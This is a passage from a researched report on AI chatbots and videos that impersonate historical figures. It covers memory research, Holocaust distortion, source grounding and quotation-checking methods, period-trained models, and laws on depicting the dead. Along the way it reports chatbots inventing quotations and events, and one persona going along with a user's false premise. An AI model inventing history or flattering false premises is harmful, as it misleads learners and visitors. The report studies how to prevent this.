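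A quotation implies both that the idea is true and that the person said it, and repetition could plausibly strengthen belief in both. This effect should matter most for quotations that many people encounter in the same wording, such as those in the Founders Museum videos or the misquotations that models have memorised. It should matter less for a sentence that a chatbot invents for one pupil, which may never appear again.

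But even a single exposure can do harm, because people often remember a fact and forget where they learned it. Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009), in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, gave undergraduates accurate texts on historical subjects and showed them related film clips. Each clip included one detail that matched the text and one that contradicted it. In the clip from *Glory*, for example, most recruits to a Black regiment in the American Civil War are former slaves, although most of the real recruits were free men from the North.

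A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, seeing a clip raised correct recall of matching details by about 50%. But when the film contradicted the text, students gave the film's version up to half the time. A second experiment with 54 students produced the same pattern. Jarrett (2009), in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*, reports that students were often confident in these wrong answers and sometimes credited them to the text.

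A general warning that films contain errors did not prevent this, but a warning about the specific error removed most or all of the effect. If chatbots work the same way, a notice that a persona may be inaccurate will do little to stop a pupil from remembering what the persona said.

Asking students to look for the errors may not help either. A later paper with the same main title tested that exercise, which history teachers often use with films, and found that it did not reduce the misinformation students absorbed. Knowing the subject is not enough, either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people picked up errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. These results should worry teachers who have pupils search for a chatbot's mistakes, although a pupil who checks each claim against a document is doing more than the film viewers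 did.

Psychologists often explain such mistakes as errors in source monitoring. According to *Face/Off*, an article about deepfaked films, memories don't come with a reliable record of their origin, so people have to infer where a mental image came from. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that source monitoring alone can't explain how people keep fact and fiction apart. Either way, a realistic video of Washington speaking gives people a vivid image whose source they may later misremember.

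### AI-edited images and false memories

An early experiment led by MIT researchers gives some indirect evidence about such images. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 American adults two minutes to view 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Next, four groups of 50 each saw a different second set of visuals. For two of the groups, AI had altered 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

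| What the group saw second | Average false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original photographs again | 2.27 |
| AI-generated videos of the originals | 2.84 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 |
| AI-generated videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 |

The last group had about twice as many false memories as the first, and was more confident in them. All four groups saw a label saying that AI had enhanced the images. The label didn't prevent false memories, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because there was no unlabelled group to compare against.

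These participants misremembered photographs they had seen minutes earlier. Nobody alive has a memory of John Adams for a video to distort, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how videos create new beliefs. Historical videos could be less powerful for this reason, or they could be more powerful because viewers have no memories to contradict them.

Conversation can distort memory too. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a related experiment in which participants watched a video of a robbery and then answered misleading questions. One question mentioned the car the robbers arrived in, although they had walked. False memories were more common when a chatbot asked the questions and commented on the answers. No follow-up to either study appears to have tested AI-animated historical figures.

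### Judging a period

*Time Machine Experiments* reports the closest thing to direct evidence on misjudgement. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than their own, even though surveys repeated over the years show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time. In the paper's experiment, 240 people were randomly assigned to talk to either Talkie, the model trained on text from before about 1930, or GPT-5.5. After a free conversation, they predicted whether their model would judge each of four morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who had talked to Talkie reported more reflection, and their belief in moral decline weakened compared with the GPT-5.5 group.

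A short session with an AI can therefore change what someone thinks of a whole period. The accuracy of the new opinion is harder to judge because, as the researchers acknowledge, Talkie's answers do not establish what people of the time believed. Talkie is also smaller and less coherent than GPT-5.5, so the two groups differed in more than the age of the AI's training text.

A typical school chatbot might have the opposite effect, because the modern models that play these roles have trouble portraying unpleasant people. A pupil who meets only softened versions of historical figures could come to believe more strongly that the past was kinder than the present. Nobody seems to have tested this, or whether a persona changes people's opinion of an individual, as SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot might have done by declining to assign blame.

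### Holocaust memory

The debate about these harms is most developed for the Holocaust, because few survivors are still alive and deniers already attack the evidence. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), which UNESCO commissioned with the World Jewish Congress, is the best-known report on the subject. It describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", seemingly based on the real mass shootings that historians call the Holocaust by bullets. Google's Bard (now Gemini) made up quotations from witnesses. When asked about the 1941 massacres at Liubar in Ukraine, Bard borrowed details from the better-known massacre at Babyn Yar, and so gave a false account of how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

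Those examples come from older models, and they show what chatbots wrote rather than what readers believed. Makhortykh's more speculative warning about trust concerns the "liar's dividend", the advantage that liars gain once everyone knows AI can make convincing fakes. A denier can dismiss a genuine recording of a survivor's testimony as AI, without having to forge anything. Makhortykh suggests that this may do more harm than the fakes themselves, but presents it as a possibility rather than a measured effect. The closest this subject comes to a case is the blogger who dismissed the genuine toast of 1783 as a forgery, which is not enough to show a general decline in trust.

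In June 2025, the year after it helped commission this report, the World Jewish Congress released its own AI-generated clip of Anne Frank. JTA's *Experts debate whether AI-generated Holocaust content aids memory or distorts it* describes the 23-second video, in which she sits at a desk, smiles and begins to write. Only one real film of her is known. The AI clip drew nearly 800 comments and 2,000 shares. One viewer wrote, "Anne Frank deserves better," while another was moved to see her in "real life".

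Frank certainly wrote at a desk, and the scene JTA describes does not attribute an opinion to her. But the footage is still invented, and the film experiments suggest that some viewers will later remember it without remembering that AI made it.

Some critics want even respectful projects to avoid AI because it could deepen mistrust of genuine Holocaust documents. Deniers already dispute these documents without AI, and have called Anne Frank's diary a forgery since the 1950s. AI footage seems more likely to affect viewers who have no such agenda but believe it is real and later learn that it is artificial. They might become more careful about AI, or they might start to doubt real photographs as well. No study appears to have followed such viewers to find out.

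Yfat Barak-Cheney, who heads the World Jewish Congress's technology and human rights institute, accepts that AI is "a convenient tool for Holocaust distortion" but told JTA that institutions that refuse to use it will "remain way behind". Many people who would never open a diary will watch a short clip. Rogoff, who worked on an animated film that has companion chatbots, made a similar case in EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024): "We wanted to go where the kids are".

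This is a serious argument, and it is easy to see why it appeals to institutions when museum visitors walked past the mannequins. But shares and comments measure attention, not learning. Supporters hope that a clip will lead people to the diary, while the educators in EdSurge's article fear that chatbots will replace such sources. A museum or school could test both predictions by counting how many people read the original source after watching a clip or using a chatbot.

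Recorded testimony has some of the same appeal and involves much less invention. In the USC Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, visitors question an on-screen Holocaust survivor, and software picks the best match from answers the survivor recorded in advance. The software may pick an answer to a different question, which can mislead in the same way as a genuine quotation in a false context, but the survivor did say every word. This method can't work for Anne Frank, who left no recorded interviews.

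### Is AI different from re-enactment and historical fiction?

Novelists, film-makers and costumed interpreters invented words for historical figures long before AI, and the memory research gives little reason to think that readers and viewers process AI's inventions differently. Butler's students learned false history from ordinary Hollywood films. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an earlier study, done without AI, in which half the participants formed complete or partial false memories of childhood after seeing a fake photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Worries about role play are not new either. In 2019, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance warned teachers against exercises in which learners imagine being directly involved in the Holocaust, partly because some learners become excited by the Nazis' power.

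The same research also supports using fiction. Film clips helped students remember accurate details as well as false ones, and an accurate AI persona might also help them remember facts.

AI differs from earlier portrayals in scale. A costumed interpreter may spend years learning one role and can talk to only one group at a time, while a single app can offer thousands of characters to anyone with a phone. A short video of a founder no longer requires actors, costumes or a film crew. More people will therefore encounter invented statements, attributed to many more historical figures, including obscure ones no filmmaker would have chosen.

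Chatbot errors also differ in kind, because they vary from one user to the next. *Glory* contains the same mistakes at every showing, so a teacher can look them up and give the specific warning that worked in Butler's experiments. A chatbot may tell 30 pupils 30 different things, so the teacher can't know in advance what to correct and can give only the general warning, which didn't work. A costumed interpreter also improvises, but a teacher standing with the class hears the same answer as the pupils and can correct it immediately.

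A chatbot's inventions also depend on what the user already believes, unlike a novelist's, which are the same in every copy of the book. For example, Character.AI's Obama chatbot went along with a journalist's false premise.

Neither point applies to scripted AI videos. The Founders Museum's Adams gives every visitor the same speech, so it is closer to a very short historical film, and a teacher can prepare a class for it as they would for a film.

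Researchers could test directly whether the form in which pupils encounter a false statement affects what they remember. They could give pupils the same statement in a passage from a novel, a film clip, a talk by a costumed interpreter or a chatbot's reply, then ask a week later what the historical figure had said and where the pupils had learned it.

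## Can grounding in sources prevent it?

Grounding means making a model answer from documents supplied to it instead of from what it learned in training. It greatly reduces invented quotations, and software can catch many of the rest by comparing each one with an archive. Invented positions are harder to prevent, because a model can work from a genuine letter and still produce a conclusion that the writer never drew.

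### Labels and instructions

The easiest remedy is a warning label. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota, visitors can talk to a life-sized animated Roosevelt in an exhibit called Talk to TR. A notice says that an AI generates the persona. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes the exhibit but does not report whether the notice affects what visitors believe. The experiments with historical films suggest that a general warning like this does little.

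Doubt expressed inside the answer may work better. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 404 participants. When an AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and did better at the task. An impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. First-person doubt is awkward for persona chatbots, because "I'm not sure" from an animated Lincoln sounds like Lincoln's own doubt.

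Developers can also tell the model not to invent anything. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) includes a prompt for generating conversations with Albert Einstein. The conversations must be witty and entertaining, and every statement must agree with well-known facts and his documented views. But the prompt comes with no documents, so the model can rely only on its training, which is where the misquotations came from.

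Even putting the facts into the prompt may not be enough. In 2024 a doctoral researcher built a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr for an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. Lamarr was an Austrian-American film star who co-invented a radio technique important to later wireless communication. The chatbot ran for 25 days on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. To ground it in source material, the researcher consulted interviews, documentaries, patents and Lamarr's autobiography. The chatbot could not look anything up, so it had only its training and 64 instructions, which covered her life, her inventions, some quotations, and limits on tone and subject.

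The maker found the dialogue hollow. The chatbot placed Lamarr's film *Ecstasy* in the 1940s, although the prompt gave the date as 1933. It also slightly altered her genuine remark about brains being more interesting than looks. One instruction included the fact that her parents had opposed her first marriage because of her husband's links to Mussolini and Hitler. Unless users asked very precisely, the chatbot mentioned only a difficult marriage and left out Nazism and her Jewish ancestry. When someone asked about her heritage, it gave vague answers about culture and resilience.

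Banning words that chatbots overuse, such as "tapestry", did not stop the chatbot from being bland. Its maker blamed both the instructions and the model's training, and came to see the 64 fragments as a poor substitute for a person. Several of the facts the chatbot got wrong or left out were in its prompt, so missing information was only part of the problem.

### Supplying the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation looks up documents for each question and gives their text to the model. A test on Canadian law suggests how the added text affects quotations. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 questions about federal legislation of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and of a version they had fine-tuned to argue from statutes. They then searched the source text for each quotation the models gave.

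| Model | Untraceable quotations, with the statute in the prompt | Untraceable quotations, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned version | 19.5% | 83.2% |

Adding the text helped a great deal, but about one quotation in five still could not be traced. The original model's 21.1% is a rough figure because it produced only 57 quotations when it had the statute. Larger models probably copy more accurately. But this test always supplied the right document, as AttriBench did when it put the author's name in the prompt, while a museum's software has to find the right one among thousands.

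Talk to TR, an animated Theodore Roosevelt, is grounded in records that curators have reviewed, a subset of the roughly 300,000 in the Roosevelt library's collection. They include biographies as well as his own writings. When a visitor asks about something Roosevelt never discussed, one model chooses a search query, one of 108 prepared stories, and a similar subject from his own time. The software then retrieves letters and book excerpts, and a second model writes the reply.

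In an example from Wang and colleagues, a visitor asks about social media. The first model picks Roosevelt's use of the press to reach people directly. The reply is "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit", followed by praise for any citizen with a just cause who can rouse the country.

The record supports the part about newspapers, but the enthusiasm for social media comes from the choice of analogy. Roosevelt also gave a famous speech in 1906 against journalists who raked up nothing but filth. If the software had used that speech instead, visitors would have heard a much less friendly opinion. Both answers would cite genuine documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-sourced analogy "remains a novel utterance that the historical figure never spoke".

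Nearly 5,000 visitors used the exhibit in its first two weeks, in July 2026, but the team has not yet measured how faithful its answers are or how often they contain anachronisms. Commercial claims deserve more caution. Computer Biology Labs' press release *To Celebrate America's 250th, Kids Can 'Chat' with George Washington* (2026) promises "historically-accurate responses" from Library of Congress archives but reports no test.

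Some developers think plain retrieval makes for dull conversation. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) calls retrieval's answers "shallow, disconnected" and describes a historical character with 1,774 first-person memories derived from biographical texts and letters. Language models rated the results more faithful. But rewriting a biographer's sentence as a first-person memory attributes new words to the figure before anyone asks a question, and checking answers against those memories would not reveal the change.

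### Answers with citations

A linked source, which Humy.ai promises for every quotation, helps only if it supports the sentence. *VeriCite* (2025) automates this test. One model writes an answer with citations, then a second model decides whether each statement must be true if the cited passages are. The system discards statements that fail. In the Roosevelt example, a letter about the press could support "I used newspapers to reach the public" but not "I would have approved of social media".

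The checking model can make mistakes too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this by changing the page in genuine legal citations to another page from the same case. GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of these errors, or 59.8% when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning, it also objected to 13.1% of correct citations. Models tended to accept a page about the same dispute without checking whether it made the precise point. Historical letters would pose a similar problem, since a person may write to the same friend about the same subject for years and change their mind.

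### Matching quotations to an archive

The strictest remedy is a rule that a chatbot may use quotation marks only for words that appear in a reliable edition. Software can enforce it after the model writes a reply and before the user sees it:

1. Extract every passage in quotation marks, along with the speaker and source that the reply names.
2. Make simplified copies of the quotation and the edition, with lower-case letters, no punctuation and modern spelling, so that "publick" becomes "public". Keep the originals for display.
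3. Search an index of the edition for passages that share several consecutive words with the quotation. Look only at the named speaker's own words.
4. Align the closest passage with the quotation, word by word, and mark every difference.
5. If the words are the same, show the quotation with its reference and the sentences around it. If they differ, substitute the edition's wording or remove the quotation marks. If the search finds nothing similar, remove both the quotation marks and the claim that the person said it.

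Here are three lines attributed to Washington, worked through by hand. Founders Online would be a suitable archive.

| Line | Closest passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "permanent alliances with any portion of the foreign world" | Farewell Address, 1796: all nine words match | Keep the quotation and show the reference |
| "entangling alliances with any portion of the foreign world" | The same passage: eight of nine words match | Restore "permanent" or remove the quotation marks |
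| "We take the stars from heaven, the red from our mother country" | None, according to O'Toole's search | Remove the line |

The phrase "entangling alliances" comes from Thomas Jefferson's 1801 inaugural address, though people often credit it to Washington. Founders Online includes Jefferson's papers, so a search that ignored the speaker could find the phrase there and wrongly confirm it as Washington's.

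Removing only the quotation marks from the third line would make things worse. A chatbot playing Washington would then say that we take the stars from heaven, and nothing would distinguish the invented line from the rest of its reply.

The check also has to be exact. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes code that calls a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. Similarity here is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. Compared with the same nine words of the Farewell Address, the "entangling" version scores

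2 × 51 / (57 + 58) = 0.89,

and passes. The code normally compares a quotation with a whole passage, which creates the opposite error. A genuine quotation of 57 characters from a passage of 500 can score no more than 2 × 57 / (57 + 500) = 0.20, so the code would call it "inaccurate". *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes software for judging how original a scientific paper is, accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6. Approximate scores like these are useful for finding the right passage, but they shouldn't decide whether the quotation marks stay, because adding or removing a "not" hardly changes them.

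Xu and colleagues use stricter categories for their legal quotations. They distinguish identical text from text that differs only in spacing or presentation, and from fragments that all appear in the statute but not next to each other. They accept joined fragments because a legal clause often depends on opening words several lines above it. Accepting them in historical quotations would be risky because it would allow the kind of splice that Jeffrey Masson complained of, so a checker for historical quotations would need to show where text was left out.

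Speech is another difficulty, because listeners can't hear which words are quoted. Talk to TR begins answering after 2.8 seconds on average, and its designers decided that no safety check should make Roosevelt stall. A model reviews his lines as he speaks, but by default it does not intervene. The exhibit's captions could mark verified quotations and give their sources, but visitors would have to look away from Roosevelt to read them.

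### What an exact match misses

An archive can contain words that the person never said. Lamarr disowned her ghostwritten autobiography, so a check against it would accept sentences she rejected. Editors' notes cause a similar problem. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports 2,741 notes by a twentieth-century editor in the digital text of one old Chinese medical book. The index therefore has to record who wrote each passage as well as each book. For remembered conversations, such as those in the Fehrenbachers' book on Lincoln, it should also record who remembered them and how much later.

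Digital copies contain errors of their own. In a test on Roosevelt's papers, the transcription model chosen by Wang and colleagues got an average of 9.9% of words wrong. If errors were spread evenly, a nine-word phrase would have a (1 − 0.099)⁹ = 39% chance of being transcribed correctly. But errors are concentrated in handwritten documents, so typed letters are transcribed much more accurately. Where a letter is badly transcribed, the check would reject a genuine quotation and accept a chatbot's quotation that copied the error. Curators at the Roosevelt library correct transcriptions against the page images, but records enter the search index before anyone has reviewed them.

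Translations need different treatment. If a chatbot does its own translation of a sentence from Anne Frank's Dutch diary, the English words may match no published edition even when the translation is good. If they do match, the wording belongs to a translator, whom the reference should name. It would be safest to show the original sentence too. Matching can be difficult even within one language. When Liu converted old Chinese books from simplified to traditional characters, the software replaced a word meaning "says" with the character for "cloud" about 14,000 times.

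Matching a quote to its source text can't show whether the quote is used in context. Frederick Douglass's words about great streams in PragerU's cartoon would match exactly, even though they are used out of context. Showing the surrounding sentences would help only viewers who read them.

The check is least useful for people who left few writings, such as Harriet Tubman, and for questions that a person never addressed. Software could stop a Tubman chatbot from inventing quotations, but most of its output would still be invented. The Roosevelt reply about social media would also pass the check, because it contains no quotation. Honest answers require a chatbot that can reply that the historical record has no answer, but developers tend to avoid such replies when they want a lively character.

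### Replaying recorded answers

Recorded-testimony systems avoid the problem by generating no words. For Dimensions in Testimony, the USC Shoah Foundation asks each Holocaust survivor about 1,000 questions and stores each answer as a separate video clip. Staff review which clips the software played in response to visitors' questions and correct bad matches by hand. The foundation says it does not edit or censor the survivors' responses.

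Gamber (2025) reports in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* that more than a dozen museums use these recordings. A newer system, Survivor Stories, also plays only recorded answers and uses no generative AI, according to Mann Publications. These systems cannot respond to subjects the interviewer never raised. Wang and colleagues see this as the main limitation and built Talk to TR partly to overcome it.

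The same principle could work for people who left writings but no recordings. Software could choose the closest passage from Roosevelt's letters and have an actor's voice read it, with the date and recipient on the screen. For many questions, it would have to report that it found nothing relevant. The Roosevelt library already has a chatbot called Campfire that answers questions from the same collection without pretending to be him. Its answers can be wrong about Roosevelt, but it doesn't present them as his words.

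### Training characters to know less

Other research tried to change the character instead of giving it better sources. *Character-LLM*, a 2023 paper by Yunfan Shao and colleagues, trained models to act as particular people, many of them historical, using profiles the researchers compiled. Part of the training taught the characters to say they did not know things they could not have known, such as later technology. This deals with obvious anachronisms, but a character may still invent a letter from his own lifetime.

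The following year Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, introduced RoleFact, which checks a character's reply after the model has drafted it. The method splits the draft into single factual claims and compares each with passages from the character's story. A claim that the passages support stays. For any other claim, the software asks the model several times whether it is true in the story. If the model says yes k times out of m, the claim stays when

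k / m ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers set at 0.6. The model then rewrites the reply without the rejected claims.

The researchers tested RoleFact on characters from films and plays, including with questions designed to mislead them. One question asks Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek* influenced him. The ordinary version accepted the friendship, while RoleFact's version denied it. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on such questions:

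| Method | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Retrieval, keeping only claims found in the passages | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| RoleFact | 0.72 | 3.7 |

The paper's advertised 18% gain is the relative increase from 0.61 to 0.72, which is 11 percentage points. More than a quarter of the claims were still unsupported. In one task, RoleFact also reduced the number of claims that revealed later parts of the story from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies.

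Keeping only claims from the retrieved passages made replies less informative, and human raters thought the characters sounded less like themselves. RoleFact avoided this by relying on the model's knowledge when its confidence was high. That compromise is sensible for *Star Wars*, where the model's knowledge is strong, but much riskier for Lincoln, because a model may be just as confident about a saying that thousands of websites wrongly credit to him. A historical version would have to treat claims backed only by the model's confidence as unverified, and would probably lose some of the liveliness that RoleFact preserved.

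Newer general models have made part of this work less necessary, since GPT-5.5 rarely slipped on modern concepts in the CHARM test.

### Larger models trained on old text

Researchers have also continued the approach of GPT-1914, the small model trained without later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult, and the models reproduce surprisingly little of the history before their cutoff dates.

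*A Language Model from 1913* asked several of these models to explain historical events and give the year of each. It used 1,744 events that a modern model could identify correctly. The table shows how often the conversational versions gave the right year and correct details for events before their own cutoff.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% |
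| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0% |

Even the best model failed on about two-thirds of the events. A persona chatbot built on one of these models might get the history of its period wrong even when its language fits the period.

Knowledge from after the cutoff date can also get into a model's training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows the model naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The same answer wrongly dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. TypewriterLM picked up the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its filter let through later volumes of journals, which libraries often catalogue under the year the journal began.

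Liu had trouble keeping later texts out of a Chinese model intended to stop at 1840. The first version dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. A much more careful second collection of 12,262 books still included at least four apparently written after 1840.

A perfect cutoff would not stop the models from inventing things. Chen and colleagues trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese and gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented events, and 92 that added something false to a real event. In one of these mixtures, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it assigns a text a lower probability, distinguished true history from false, averaging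 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

Its writing did not reflect this difference. It expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the old texts it learned from, in which an official says "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness and then gives a detailed answer. None of the seven English and Japanese models they also tested expressed uncertainty reliably either. All eight models were small and had only learned to predict text, without the later training that teaches chatbots to decline to answer.

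A period chatbot would therefore need extra training to admit ignorance, and that training can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score Talkie's replies while training it to follow instructions, and an early version ended up writing in listicles.

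## Who may put words in the mouths of the dead, and what must be disclosed?

Checking quotations against an archive does not stop people who knowingly make videos of scenes that never happened. In the autumn of 2025, users of an OpenAI app made many such videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI changed its policy on depicting the dead because his family objected.

### The King videos

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turned typed descriptions into realistic ten-second videos with sound, along with an app for sharing them. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) reports a million downloads in less than five days. Living users had a setting to decide whether others could put them in videos, but the families of dead people had none.

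WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, an NPR story, describes clips of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), citing The Washington Post, describes another in which he makes monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. In a milder one, he buys jewellery and shouts, "This was my dream all along." Most of these clips were too absurd to mislead many people about what King said. They were offensive mainly because they ridiculed him, often with racist stereotypes.

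At first OpenAI offered families very little. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported on 8 October that the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company not to use their likeness. OpenAI did not explain what counted as recent, so it was unclear whether the policy covered King, who had been dead for 57 years. That week Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, begged people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. King's daughter Bernice, who runs the King Center in Atlanta, replied on X: "I concur concerning my father. Please stop."

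On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused videos of King while it strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". The statement still mentioned "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, but said that families should ultimately control how others use a public figure's likeness. Any estate could now ask OpenAI to exclude someone from Sora, and the statement did not limit this to recent deaths. Bernice King did not accept that free speech was at stake in many of the clips, and wrote that "they were foolishness" in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*.

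The new policy was an opt-out, so each family had to discover the problem and complain. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* cites an unnamed Hollywood agency executive who said there was no formal process and that attempts had been "slow and cumbersome". Other historical figures stayed available, according to Munshi. Blocking new videos of King did not remove the old ones, which were still circulating on social media a week later, according to UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025).

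The Sora app lasted less than seven months. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date and 24 September as the date when outside developers would lose access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to broader cuts to projects that used a lot of computing power, not to the complaints. The Information reported in October that the model might return. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it as a professional film-making tool, but they had not agreed terms.

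OpenAI's promise to estates was about Sora, so for now it applies to no product. It is unclear whether a new owner would keep the promise, or whether OpenAI would honour the same requests for still images made in ChatGPT. The promise never covered other companies' video tools, such as Google's Veo.

### What the law protects after death

In the United States and Britain, defamation law protects the reputations of the living, so relatives generally can't sue over a lie about a dead person unless it also damages their own reputations. If someone faked a speech in which Martin Luther King Jr. defended segregation, his children would probably have no libel claim, even if many people believed it. Some countries give the dead more protection. In Germany, disparaging the memory of a dead person can be a crime.

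American heirs rely instead on the right of publicity, which controls commercial use of a person's name, voice and likeness. In many states it passes to heirs like other property. Georgia, where King lived, has recognised this since 1982, when the King Center won a case against a company that sold plastic busts of him. But the right has little to do with accuracy. A mug printed with King's exact words may infringe it, while a novel that invents a speech for him usually doesn't.

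The rules differ by state, and Georgetown law professor Kristelia García told NPR they may not always apply to deepfakes. This left companies with "little legal downside" to waiting until someone complained.

### California's rule on replicas

California already required consent to use a dead celebrity's likeness in merchandise or advertising, but exempted most books, plays and films. AB 1836, enacted in September 2024 and effective from 1 January 2025, added a rule for digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), anyone who makes or distributes such a replica in a film, video or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes them $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

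The exceptions are broad. News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody do not require consent. A documentary or biographical work may also show people as themselves, with "some degree of fictionalization". It loses this protection only if its maker intends to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeeds. The law therefore allows a museum to invent words for King, provided that it does not present them as a real recording.

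Protection ends 70 years after death, so it does not cover Washington, Lincoln, Harriet Tubman, Theodore Roosevelt or Anne Frank. Albert Einstein's protection ended in April 2025. The right also ends if the person left it to nobody and has no surviving spouse, children, grandchildren or parents. Heirs must register their claim with the state and can recover damages only for uses after they register.

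### New York's rule on performers

New York's rule is narrower. It covers actors, singers, dancers and musicians who lived in the state when they died, and it lasts for 40 years. Ochoa points out in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the law applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021. This limit is easy to miss because it is not in the main text of the statute. It means the law covers few of the people who appear in history lessons so far.

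The original law let film-makers use a replica without permission if a conspicuous notice in the credits said that the heirs had not authorised it. An amendment in force since 11 December 2025 removed this defence (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the civil rights law*, 2025). The amendment also extended the rule against unauthorised replicas from scripted fiction and live music to audiovisual works and sound recordings in general. Only people who know that they are using an unauthorised replica are liable, and they owe at least $2,000 plus any profits from the replica.

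Parody, satire, commentary, documentaries and docudramas remain exempt. The old text protected historical works "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", while the new text protects those "including some degree of fictionalization". Courts may eventually have to decide how much fictionalization the exemption allows.

Another New York law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, according to Mondaq's *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI generated performers in advertising*. It applies only to advertisements.

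### Labels in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure but not the heirs' consent. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. Three of them matter here:

- Companies that supply chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
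- Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". This excludes a chatbot's text. Animated videos of the founders are harder to classify. A video of John Adams could falsely appear "truthful" because viewers may well believe that he said the words, even though he died before film existed and nobody will mistake it for an authentic recording. Whether Adams counts as an "existing" person is also debatable. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake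 labelling under the AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines counted things that could once have existed, such as historical events, as existing, which suggests a broad reading.

Under the Act, the maker of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act has no separate exception for documentaries. The law firm Covington notes that under the draft guidelines, a deepfake needs a label even if its maker did not intend to deceive. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the Act differently.

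The Act could also apply to American museums and companies. According to Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI*, the final guidelines apply the rules to content on the "globally accessible internet".

### A chatbot, a museum video and a viral clip

Suppose there are three AI versions of a civil rights leader who died recently enough for the American laws to apply. A school uses a text chatbot that answers as her, a museum shows a video in which she describes her life, and someone posts a realistic clip of her robbing a shop.

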